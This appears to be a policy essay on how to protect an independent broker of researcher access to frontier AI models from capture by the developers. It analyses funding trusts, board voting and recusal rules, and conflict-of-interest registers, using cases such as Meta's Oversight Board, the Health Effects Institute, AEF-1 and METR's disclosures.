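Paolo Carozza, a board co-chair, credits Meta with supporting a level of public scrutiny that other companies have not yet accepted (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Defenders can add that Meta has topped up the trust three times, most recently a year after the board publicly rebuked it. Without the board, no outside body could have reversed Meta's decisions for users, and the "shaheed" rule might still be in place. This is a strong defence if the alternative is having no board at all.

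The strongest argument against the board is that the trust protects the board's freedom in the matters Meta cares least about. This argument holds even if no one softened a ruling. Restoring a post does Meta almost no harm, so it can let outsiders decide such cases while it keeps control of the general rules and much of the evidence. Meta also decides whether the board will exist in 2029, and in the meantime it can point to an independent body that reviews its work. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported that the board admitted to "frustrations" in its five-year review.

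The critics describe the limits more accurately, but the same record is evidence against calling the Oversight Board captured. A captured board would persistently favor Meta, and this board's published decisions repeatedly went against the company. The budget cuts don't prove that Meta was punishing the board either. Platformer connected them to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure, and Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) described them as part of a year in which Meta had been dismantling much of its moderation system anyway.

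The approach of 2028 may also be giving the board a reason not to offend AI developers, because some of the companies it is advising could become its next funders. In July 2026 it published work suggesting that leading AI models might restrict free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described this work as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. In October the board advised AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). The board has relevant experience, and its advice may be sound.

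### What a trust can hold for a broker

A broker's trust could hold cash and investments, as the Oversight Board's does, but not next year's model, which doesn't exist yet and will belong to the developer. The Oversight Board has a milder version of this problem. When Meta promised money through 2028, it separately promised to keep referring difficult cases, and only the money went into the trust. The board can find cases without Meta's help, since Meta referred only eight of the appeals the board received in 2024. Our researcher can't get developer A's activations without the developer's help.

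A trust can, however, own a contract, so developer A could agree with the trustees to supply grey-box access to each new model for a fixed number of years. If developer A broke the agreement, a court would be more likely to award money than to order access, so the contract should set a sum that it pays into the trust for every month it withholds a model. The money would not replace the access a researcher needs to answer their question, but it would make it expensive for developer A to drop the broker quietly. If a developer refuses to sign, only a law could oblige it to provide access.

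Some of the Oversight Board's terms are worth copying. Unspent money should never return to the funder, and the trustees should be able to pay the broker without the funder's consent. The broker should leave out the funder's right to swap assets, which developer A could try to use to replace $5 million in cash with $5 million of credits for its own models, valued at its list price. Trustees should also be free to set up a new organisation or work with other developers without asking the existing ones. The agreement should give someone outside the broker, perhaps a university, the right to take the trustees to court, because a trust set up for a purpose, unlike an ordinary trust, has no beneficiaries who can do this.

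### Endowment, rolling commitment or annual grants

Suppose the example broker costs $6 million a year to run. An endowment would have to cover this from its returns indefinitely. If the trustees can safely spend 4 to 5% of the fund each year, they need $120 million to $150 million. Spending more is risky even for an experienced institution. The Rhodes Trust, which pays for scholarships at Oxford, withdrew £25.4 million in the year to June 2025 from investments worth £422 million, or 6%, according to its *Finance and Investment Report*. Its investment gains that year were £21.4 million, less than it withdrew. At the same spending rate, a board that costs $30 million a year would need $600 million to $750 million. Meta's announced contributions to the Oversight Board total about $323 million, far too little to endow it.

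A rolling commitment is cheaper. The funder pays $30 million at the outset to cover the current year and the next four, then adds $6 million every year so that four future years are always funded. A fixed sum of $30 million gives the broker the same starting balance, but the funder doesn't replace what the broker spends. With annual grants, the broker never has more than the current year's money.

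Money a broker already holds has the same effect as the notice period in the earlier calculation of when a broker would suppress a report. The table uses the same assumptions (G and V are 1 and d is 0.8), except that one funder pays for everything. It shows how high the probability of losing the funding must be before the broker would do better to stay silent.

| Years since the start | Annual grants | Fixed sum | Rolling commitment | Endowment |
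|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.61 | never |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.61 | never |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.61 | never |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 | never |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 | never |

After four years the fixed sum protects the broker no better than an annual grant. The rolling commitment continues to protect the broker only if the funder has to make the yearly payment. If the payment is voluntary, the broker has a fixed sum and can only hope for renewal, which is close to the Oversight Board's situation.

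An endowment has a cost that the table leaves out. A broker that nobody can defund will also survive if it becomes lazy, or if its work no longer matters, and AI changes fast enough for that to be a real danger. Annual grants are better than they look when they come from funders with no stake in the findings. A public research agency is unlikely to cut off the broker for embarrassing developer A, so for that report q is close to zero and the short runway hardly matters. (Developers can also pay into a common pool, which is a separate remedy.)

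The best of these options for the example broker seems to be a contractual rolling commitment of about four years, with part of the money coming from outside the industry. The access contracts should last as long as the funding, because a broker with no new models to offer would have little work for its staff even if it could still pay them. Even a full endowment would leave the threshold for developer A at 0.5, because that figure came from the loss of access alone.

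## Checking board seats, appointments and vetoes

Developers can capture even a broker with secure funding if they can influence the people who govern it. A governing board usually hires the director, sets the rules for admitting researchers and settles disputes that staff can't. Developers appoint only three of the example broker's nine board members, but a minority of that size can prevail in most votes.

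### Influence with and without a vote

A voting seat is the easiest kind of influence to spot. An observer from developer A has no vote but reads the board papers and hears the discussion. That gives developer A another way to learn about our researcher's study before it starts, and the independent members may speak less freely.

The power to nominate members can matter more than the seats themselves. On a board of nine, three developer nominees need two more votes for a simple majority. If the developers can also choose two of the "independent" members, they may have that majority before the first meeting. The power to remove members influences them more slowly. A member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy whoever decides on it, and Meta's right to make the Oversight Board's trustees resign gives those trustees a similar reason not to annoy Meta.

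Some decisions may be reserved matters, which the board can't settle without a particular party's consent. A developer without a board seat can hold such a veto, for instance through a clause in its supply contract that forbids the broker from changing its publication rules without the developer's permission.

Advisory committees can influence a board by choosing what reaches it. Suppose a committee of developers' engineers ranks the example broker's 240 applications, and the board only has time to review the top 100. Even if the board treats those 100 fairly, the committee's ranking has already excluded the other 140.

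### What three votes out of nine can do

Suppose the three developer nominees always vote together, each of the six independents is equally likely to vote either way, and a simple majority decides. The nominees then need two independents to vote with them. The independents can vote in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. In one of these, nobody sides with the nominees, and in six, exactly one person does. The nominees win in the other 57, or 89% of the time. A single member whose eight colleagues all voted at random would be on the winning side only 64% of the time.

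Real board members don't vote at random. If each independent sides with the developers only 30% of the time, the developers still win 58% of votes, and at 20% they win 34%. Independents do better if they talk to each other, because any five of them can outvote the developers. The developers' advantage is therefore greatest on questions where the independents have no settled view. Many of these questions will be technical, and the independents may look to the developers for guidance.

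The developers might not vote together either. They are competitors, and one may be happy to see another embarrassed. They are more likely to agree on general rules that would bind them all, such as how long a company may delay a report. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which describes the work of a non-profit that six large AI companies run together, gives some evidence that they can. In March 2025 the Forum published a proposal, reflecting preliminary thinking across its member companies, on which biological safety test results should go to the public, which only to trusted experts, and which to nobody.

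### Absences, recusal and quorum

Founders may want a larger majority for important decisions. If a decision needs six votes of the full board, the three developers can't block something that all six independents support unless an independent is absent. If each independent misses one meeting in ten, the developers will have a veto at 47% of meetings, because at least one independent will be absent.

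Requiring two-thirds of the members present doesn't solve this. With eight members present, two-thirds still means six votes, and only five of the eight are independents. A three-fifths rule would let those five carry the vote, but if a second independent were absent, the remaining four could not.

Recusal means a member with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision. Its effect depends on who steps aside and how the board counts votes. The table shows how often the developers would get the outcome they want if the independent members voted at random. "Majority" means more than half of those voting, and "six votes" means six votes are required however many members attend.

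| Who steps aside or is absent | Majority: proposal they want passes | Majority: proposal they oppose fails | Six votes: proposal they want passes | Six votes: proposal they oppose fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 89% | 89% | 66% | 98% |
| One independent absent | 81% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| Developer A's nominee steps aside | 66% | 89% | 34% | 98% |
| All three nominees step aside | 34% | 66% | 2% | 98% |

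If only developer A's nominee steps aside, the other two developers' nominees find it harder to pass a proposal but just as easy to stop one, because under the six-vote rule leaving the room has the same effect as voting against. This is a poor result for a broker, since a developer will usually want to stop a proposal. Even when all three nominees leave, the six independents have to be unanimous to pass one. A better rule would require two-thirds of the members entitled to vote on the matter, which would be four of the six independents when all three nominees are out.

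The charter should also specify what happens when a vote fails. Suppose the broker's staff have approved our researcher's study and the developers oppose it. If the board must confirm the approval with six votes, the developers stop the study 98% of the time. If the approval stands unless six votes overturn it, they stop it 66% of the time. If their nominees must also recuse themselves under that second rule, they stop it 2% of the time.

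A quorum is the smallest attendance at which a meeting is valid, and developers can exploit one that is too low or too high. With a quorum of five, three developer nominees and two independents can hold a meeting at which the nominees are the majority. With a quorum of seven, the nominees can prevent any meeting by staying away, since there are only six independents. If members who recuse themselves don't count towards a quorum of seven, the board can never decide a case from which all three nominees are barred. Requiring at least four independents, regardless of who else attends, avoids all of these problems.

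Recusal doesn't work for general rules, because every developer has an interest in them, so the developers' nominees would never vote on anything important. The charter could instead require a majority of the independent members as well as of the whole board. That would reduce how often the developers can pass a rule they want from 89% of the time to 34%, but they could still block a rule they dislike as often as before. Removing that power too would require taking away their votes.

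### Why a broker might want developers on its board

There are decent reasons to let developers keep their votes. Developers know which kinds of access are feasible and what a given request would expose, and a board without that knowledge may not be able to tell a real security problem from an excuse. A company may also be more willing to give a broker access to a model's internals if it can question the broker's security decisions as a board member. A company that helped make the rules may be more likely to follow them and keep supplying access.

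Companies don't necessarily send engineers to sit on boards, which weakens the argument for giving them seats because of their knowledge. Of the six people on the Frontier Model Forum's board, at least four have job titles in policy or in public or global affairs. The Forum's biological expertise comes in through working groups below the board, which include outside specialists.

A broker can get this knowledge without giving developers votes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the bodies that would assign AI evaluations let companies give technical input on a request for proposals but not vote on who gets the work. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting the evaluator's conflict of interest or missing qualification, but it could not pick the evaluator. Under a similar rule, developer A could object to our researcher on security grounds by writing to the example broker, and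 the board could have an outside expert check the objection.

A developer's commitment to supply models is harder to replace. If a developer will supply models only in return for a vote, the founders have to choose between a compromised board and having less to offer. A long supply contract would secure the commitment better. If the developer refuses both a contract and a non-voting role, that strongly suggests it wants the seat to influence the broker's decisions.

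### The Frontier Model Forum: a board of member companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum is not an access broker and doesn't claim to be independent of the industry. According to its *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and their representatives form its operating board. Each company has one seat, and no outsiders sit on the board.

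In their launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide strategy. In 2024 the Forum's website still promised one. The Forum's current description of its governance doesn't mention an advisory board, and neither does its 2025 annual report. Such a board couldn't have outvoted the companies, but anyone joining a new broker should ask to see its independent seats filled before it opens, rather than rely on a promise to add them later.

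In 2025 the Forum took on a role closer to a broker's. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors had set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million scheme whose aims include independent evaluation of frontier models. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund directly. That November the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

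So the companies' representatives now oversee the body that pays for research on the companies' models, while the philanthropic donors have no seat on its board. This isn't evidence that any grant was biased. Somebody had to take over, and the money might otherwise have gone unspent. But control moved from an outside administrator to the industry, and the annual report doesn't mention a vote on whether it should. A broker that relies on an outside partner to vet researchers or hold funds should decide in advance who would replace that partner.

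### The Health Effects Institute: two sponsors who disagree

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston funds research on air pollution. Its main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) says they chartered it together in 1980. Dan Greenbaum, then HEI's president, explained its origins in a talk (Greenbaum 2022, in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*). He said a 1977 law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions, which led to "dueling, defensive science" that advanced nobody's understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives wanted research that both sides could trust.

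The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on who joins the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The board appoints two committees without approval from the EPA or the sponsors. One selects studies by competition, and the other reviews the results, which HEI publishes whether they are positive or negative. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists no director as an employee of a vehicle maker. Most directors are academics or former officials.

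The Health Effects Institute (HEI) draws on its sponsors' knowledge without giving them votes on the research. HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from both committees, but let them comment on a draft call for proposals and join a laboratory visit if they have the best expertise for it. They can also sit on a committee on emerging technologies, which gives advice but has no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. If several committee members have to step aside from a decision, HEI invites outside consultants to supply the missing expertise. People from the sponsors may also review some special reports before publication if they have unique expertise. This exception looks riskier, and a broker that copied it should at least publish the reviewers' comments.

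HEI's design faced a serious test in the late 1990s. Harvard's Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA used both to support new limits on fine particles, and people in Congress and industry looked for faults in the methods. Some demanded the raw data, which the researchers had collected under a promise of confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis.

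HEI's role was very close to an access broker's, because it stood between the holders of confidential data and the outsiders who wanted the data checked. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of interested parties and scientists suggested questions at the start, and a separate panel reviewed the results.

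The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) put the difference at 28% for the Six Cities data and 18% for the larger study, almost the same as the original figures. However, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths. The institute got about half its money from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, yet its findings strengthened the case for regulating their products.

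This is only one case, though, and it is less reassuring for a broker than it looks. The EPA, which provided the other half of the money, had relied on the original studies, so either answer would have suited one sponsor. The data holders also requested the reanalysis themselves, presumably because they expected to pass. Developer A has less reason to invite a study of whether its model behaves differently when tested.

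The rivalry between HEI's sponsors also makes their say over the board acceptable, because a candidate who would favour vehicle makers still needs the EPA's approval. The example broker's developers have no such opponent, so if they had to approve its independent members, they would be choosing the people meant to oversee them. To copy HEI, the broker would have to give an equal say to a body that wants the findings, such as a public research agency or an association of researchers.

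Even then, the balance can shift. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. (The EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research, so it remained HEI's largest funder overall.)

If sponsors have no say in which studies are chosen, the research may be less useful to them. *Air Quality Standards* (US Government Accountability Office (GAO), 1986) reported that EPA and industry officials both considered HEI's work credible and objective, but the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of it as highly relevant to current policy questions. GAO suggested that the EPA and HEI discuss the choice of projects more openly. This matters less for a broker, because a developer's opinion of which studies are relevant is not a very good guide to which ones the public needs.

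### The US audit regulator: a limit on accountants

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, five members and required that exactly two be, or have been, certified public accountants. The rule guarantees that somebody on the board understands auditing, and it prevents the profession from holding a majority.

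The limit does little to protect the board in votes. Two accountants who vote together need only one of their three colleagues, and if those three vote at random, the accountants win seven times in eight, almost as often as the developers' 57 in 64. The board is better protected by the rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission, not the audit firms, appoints its members and that they must work for the board full-time. An accountant on the board may sympathise with the profession but doesn't have to follow a firm's instructions.

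The example broker could replace its three developer nominees with two or three people who have built frontier models and no longer work for a developer, and let the independent members choose them. Their past jobs and any shares they hold would need a separate check. The broker would keep most of the technical knowledge but lose whatever commitment it had gained from the developers by giving them seats.

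### Clauses to look for in a charter

If developers do keep their seats, the charter of a nine-member board like the example broker's should contain terms close to these:

- Independent members choose their own successors. If developers have any say, a public funder or a researchers' association has an equal one.
- Only the other independents can remove an independent member, and only for reasons that the charter lists.
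- A meeting is valid when four independents attend, with or without the developers' nominees.
- All developer nominees leave the room, and receive no papers, when the board discusses a particular researcher, study or report. This applies even if the model belongs to a competitor. The independents settle any dispute about who must leave.
- The board counts votes as a share of the members entitled to vote on the matter. If a vote to overturn a staff decision fails, the decision stands.
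- Any two independents can put an item on the agenda, including an application that a committee ranked low.
- The broker publishes every right of consent that a developer holds, including any in a supply contract.

The amendment clause needs the closest reading, because an amendment can undo any of the other clauses. If a simple majority of the nine can rewrite the charter, the developers need only two of the six independents, and on the coin-toss assumption they succeed 57 times in 64. Requiring the consent of five independents reduces that to 7 times in 64.

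## Checking staff moves, job offers and ownership ties

The example broker's board can't look closely at 240 applications a year, so staff decide most of them. Suppose our researcher's request for developer A's activations goes to a staff member who left developer A fourteen months ago. He still owns shares in the company, and last week he talked to his old manager about going back. Even if the broker's charter were flawless, outsiders would have little reason to trust his decision.

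### What to record and what to do about it

A broker should keep a register of ties for everyone who can influence a decision, including board members and outside reviewers. For each person, it should list jobs and consulting work from the past four years, any talks about future work, even informal ones, and any shares or options in a developer. It should list the same ties for their partners, dependants, parents and siblings. Each entry should include dates, the sums involved and the subject of the work.

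A sentence or two is enough to disclose who paid for past work, what the work was, and whether it has ended. For example, in the medical study *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), two authors disclosed past contract work for OpenAI's health and safety initiatives. They added that the work was unrelated to the study's topics and had ended before they began the research.

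When the broker finds a tie, it can disclose it and let the person carry on, recuse the person from certain decisions, or keep the person out of the job for as long as the tie lasts (exclusion). The table gives a reasonable starting point for ties to developer A, though the exact periods are a matter of judgement.

| Tie to developer A | Decisions about developer A | Decisions about developers B and C |
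|---|---|---|
| Person, partner or dependant owns shares or options | Exclude until sold | Exclude until sold |
| Person is discussing a job there | Recuse | Disclose |
| Person worked or consulted there in the past two years | Recuse | Disclose |
| Person worked or consulted there two to four years ago | Disclose | Disclose |
| Close relative works there | Recuse | Disclose |

The rule on shares should be the strictest because someone who owns shares in developer A gains when A looks good and may also gain when developer B looks bad. Every application to the example broker concerns one of three competitors, so a shareholder who stepped aside from all the affected decisions would have nothing left to decide. The simplest solution is to sell the shares before starting the job. An index fund that holds a small slice of every large company is a much weaker tie, and banning such funds would exclude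 most people with a pension. Former employees of an unlisted company may be unable to sell their shares, and until they can, they could give technical advice without making decisions.

People need to know these rules before a case arises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators working inside a developer, recommends that the two sides agree on independence and conflicts of interest before a review begins. The same timing suits a broker, because a rule written after a conflict is discovered will look like a judgment of one person.

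### AEF-1, clause by clause

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. It applies to evaluators, not brokers, but it is the closest thing the field has to a common rule on these ties. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*). METR's staff also contributed to the standard (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the rules that readers use to judge them. Adan and colleagues object that organisations which could already meet such standards did most of the drafting.

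Section 2.2 deals with control of the organisation. The developer under evaluation must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. Item 3 requires disclosure of any shares that the developer's competitors own in the evaluator. Item 5 covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

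According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 requires more than disclosure of personal shareholdings. People must step aside if they or their immediate family directly own equity in the company under evaluation.

If the example broker's staff member were an evaluator, his shares would disqualify him. If he sold them, he would no longer be disqualified, and he could answer "no" to the question about simultaneous work because he left developer A fourteen months ago and has not returned. Only the general duty to disclose would cover his old job and last week's conversation, and only if he or his employer decided they were relevant.

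### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In a post published on 28 November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between AI companies, the Forum's members and the charities that fund many of them. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he critiqued on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). His main complaint is that AEF-1 ignores rules that medicine and academic publishing have long taken for granted.

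One of these is a look-back period. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper, while AEF-1's question about employment covers only the present. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past ties that this question misses. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. They later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others. The AEF-1 checklist in that report doesn't mention his old job.

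Neither example shows that past work changed a finding. Someone who has left a company may be fond of it or resent it, and may know unusually well where to look for problems. But readers can only weigh these possibilities if they know about the job, and an evaluator could answer a question covering four years of past work with very little effort.

The example about job talks is more serious. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, since discussing a job isn't employment. METR disclosed the talks in the report's disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, although the checklist question didn't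 require it to.

Disclosure helps, but METR's team was small enough that one person could have had a lot of influence on this study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage).

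The conclusions also depended heavily on judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's models alone gave 1.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4, so somebody had to decide how much weight to give each figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely more than usual on the people who saw it.

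It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high figure might impress investors shortly before a stock market listing, but it might also alarm regulators. This makes bias harder to detect, because an outsider doesn't know whether to look for a figure that is too high or too low. It also strengthens the case for recusal, which works without anyone knowing what the company wants. In a small team, the person in job talks could perhaps have moved to another project, or METR could have asked someone else to redo the parts that depended most on that person's judgement.

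### Competitors and donors

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not mention that company's competitors, so in principle OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the internals of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

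The public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that they don't show that Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but would not bar the arrangement.

A part-owner of Goodfire that competes with OpenAI would, if anything, prefer a harsh assessment of OpenAI, and it might like to hear what Goodfire learns there, so the worry here isn't capture by OpenAI. A broker has the same problem if developer B owns part of a body that reviews requests for developer A's models. For such cases, Bak-Coleman points to the rules American heart specialists use when writing treatment guidelines. Under those rules, a tie to a company counts if its product competes with one the guideline covers. A panel member with that tie can join the discussion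 but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

The Forum has since asked for more than AEF-1 requires. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, calls for embedded evaluation organisations that no frontier AI company owns or governs, whether or not it is the company being evaluated. The organisations also can't have other significant business with these companies or receive any reward that depends on the findings. A small stake like the one Anthropic bought might still be acceptable, since owning some of a company's shares isn't the same as owning the company. The Forum describes AEF-1 as one example of such terms and accepts that much more work is needed.

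The criticism of donors is harder to answer with a rule. Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He thinks this doesn't address the problem, because the public has to trust the whole structure, not only the individuals in it.

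A donor's stake can be large enough to make this concern reasonable. Suppose a donor covers a third of the example broker's $6 million budget and owns $1 billion of shares in developer A. If a report lowered developer A's value by 1%, the donor would lose $10 million, more than the broker spends in a year. This donor isn't the disinterested outsider a broker needs to balance industry money, even if they never think about the potential loss and support the broker because they worry about AI. The register should therefore include large donors and their holdings.

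Still, Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His evidence shows ties, but he doesn't identify any finding that a tie altered. He compiled the map with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report mistakes, so readers should check any link they rely on. Some of the ties are not to companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. That closeness could produce a shared outlook, though not necessarily one that favours developers.

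### METR's "reasonable person" test

To apply METR's conflict policy, staff write down the full details of every potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, along with what each person contributed. They then imagine publishing all of it and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

This covers much more than AEF-1's checklist. It has no time limit and no list of relatives, so an old job, a sister's shares or a conversation with a former manager would all count. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider. They know and probably like the colleague they are judging, and they may need that colleague to finish the work on time. A broker could keep the question but have a real outsider answer it, such as someone at a university who has no dealings with the developers.

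Trust is also a flawed measure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 experimental study by Cain and colleagues, found that people don't discount a conflicted adviser's claims enough after a disclosure. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) draws on that work to warn that disclosure can even increase trust, perhaps because the adviser seems honest for admitting the conflict. A conflict could therefore pass METR's test because disclosing it reassures people, even though the person's judgement is as doubtful as before. A better question for the outsider is "Would you let this person decide if someone equally qualified were available?"

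Disclosure seems to do more good when an expert whose job is to look for bias reads it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), whose authors had declared conflicts of interest, went through this kind of review at the research organisation RAND. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the disclosures before they started. RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the conflicted parties. The example broker could have a sample of its decisions reviewed in this way each year.

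### Does the prospect of a job make people lenient?

Economists have two main hypotheses about how people behave when they expect to work for the industry they oversee. One is that they do favours for a future employer. The other is that they work harder and act tougher, because a strong record shows their skill to everyone who might hire them. Either can be true, depending on the person and the case.

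Credit ratings provide evidence of favours to future employers. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. Because a good rating may simply reflect a good company, they compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company, before and after the period leading up to the job change. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of the other companies they covered, so it is unlikely that they were just generous raters.

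Evidence from law enforcement, by contrast, mostly supports the second hypothesis. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how aggressive each case was by, for example, the damages collected and whether the chief executive was a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, though the study found some signs of favours among lawyers based in Washington.

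Much of this is probably because the analysts joined the companies they had been judging, while most of the departing lawyers joined firms that defend such companies. A defence firm wants somebody who knows how to win, and it isn't harmed when its new recruit wins a case against a company it has no ties to. Court cases are also public, so any law firm can see who did well.

A broker's staff seem more like the analysts. The obvious next employer for an expert on model access is a developer, and developer A can see what happened to its own requests. Other employers see very little, because a quietly delayed application leaves no public trace. Suppose doing favours would raise a staff member's chance of a job offer by 5 percentage points, and tough, skilful work would raise it by 20 points if employers could see all of it. If the benefit of tough work is proportional to the share of it that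 employers see, it exceeds the benefit of favours only when they see more than a quarter.

This gives a broker another reason to publish its decisions, with any sensitive details removed, under the names of the people who made them. Staff who argue well against a developer could then show that work to other employers. The comparison with analysts and lawyers is only an analogy, since nobody has run either study on people who arrange access to AI models.

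### Cooling-off periods and a small pool of experts

A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass before someone may move between a broker and a developer, or work on matters involving that developer. The usual objection is that too few people understand frontier models for a broker to turn any of them away. Those who do have often worked for a developer, and some now oversee the industry. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes how former OpenAI staff founded AVERI, which aims to set standards for auditing AI models.

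Suppose seven of the example broker's twenty staff came from developers within the past two years: four from developer A, two from B and one from C. Each staff member handles twelve applications a year. If the broker barred all seven from deciding any applications, the other thirteen could handle 156 at the same pace, leaving 84 undecided.

If the broker barred staff only from decisions about their former employers, it would lose almost no capacity to handle applications. Applications are divided among developers roughly in proportion to their shares of access, so about 120 a year concern developer A. Handling those takes ten people, and sixteen would still be eligible. The four who came from developer A could work on the other 120.

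The shortage is real for rarer skills. Perhaps only five of the twenty can judge a request for a model's activations, and three of those five came from developer A. That leaves two people to assess our researcher's application, and a delay if one of them falls ill. The three could still answer technical questions in writing, with their answers kept on file, while someone else decides. The broker could also borrow a specialist from a university, as the Health Effects Institute invites outside consultants when its committee members have to step aside. The shortage is a good reason not to ban former developer staff from working at a broker, but these options make it a weak reason to abandon recusal.

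Moves in the other direction are harder to control. Making departing staff wait before they join a developer helps to protect confidential information, because some of it goes out of date during the wait. It does less to discourage favours, because it only postpones the reward. If a person values next year's income at 80% of this year's, as in the earlier calculations, a six-month wait lowers the value of the job by about 11%. The wait would matter more if the developer refused to hold the job open. Waiting periods can also be hard to enforce. California, where several frontier developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

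The broker could pay staff who leave to wait voluntarily before joining a developer. If two staff members on $200,000 a year leave for developers each year, six months' pay for both costs $200,000, or about 3% of the broker's budget. The broker could afford this, but a paid wait would deter favours even less than an unpaid one, because the person loses no income.

A look-back review is cheaper and deals with the favours directly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires US rating agencies to check whether a conflict influenced a rating when someone who worked on it in the previous year joins the company concerned. At the example broker, a colleague would reread about twelve files whenever somebody left for a developer. Twelve files are too few for statistics, but the colleague could still find a refusal without a good reason, and the broker could then reopen the application. The review should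 cover at least a year, because the analysts inflated ratings before they moved, and favours may start well before anyone mentions a job.

Staff should also have to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and the broker should make this easy. If reporting talks hurts people's chances of promotion or their working relationships, they will keep quiet until they have signed a contract. The broker only needs to give the person's files about that developer to a colleague, and return them some months later if the talks don't lead to a job.

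The broker also needs a rule about staff friendships with former colleagues. An employee of developer A who is worried about an unreleased model might confide in a friend at the broker, and could lose their job for it. Developer A might also accuse the broker of encouraging leaks and use that as a reason to end the broker's access. The broker should tell its staff in advance not to seek confidential information from friends, and to direct anyone with a serious concern to a lawyer or an official whistleblowing channel.

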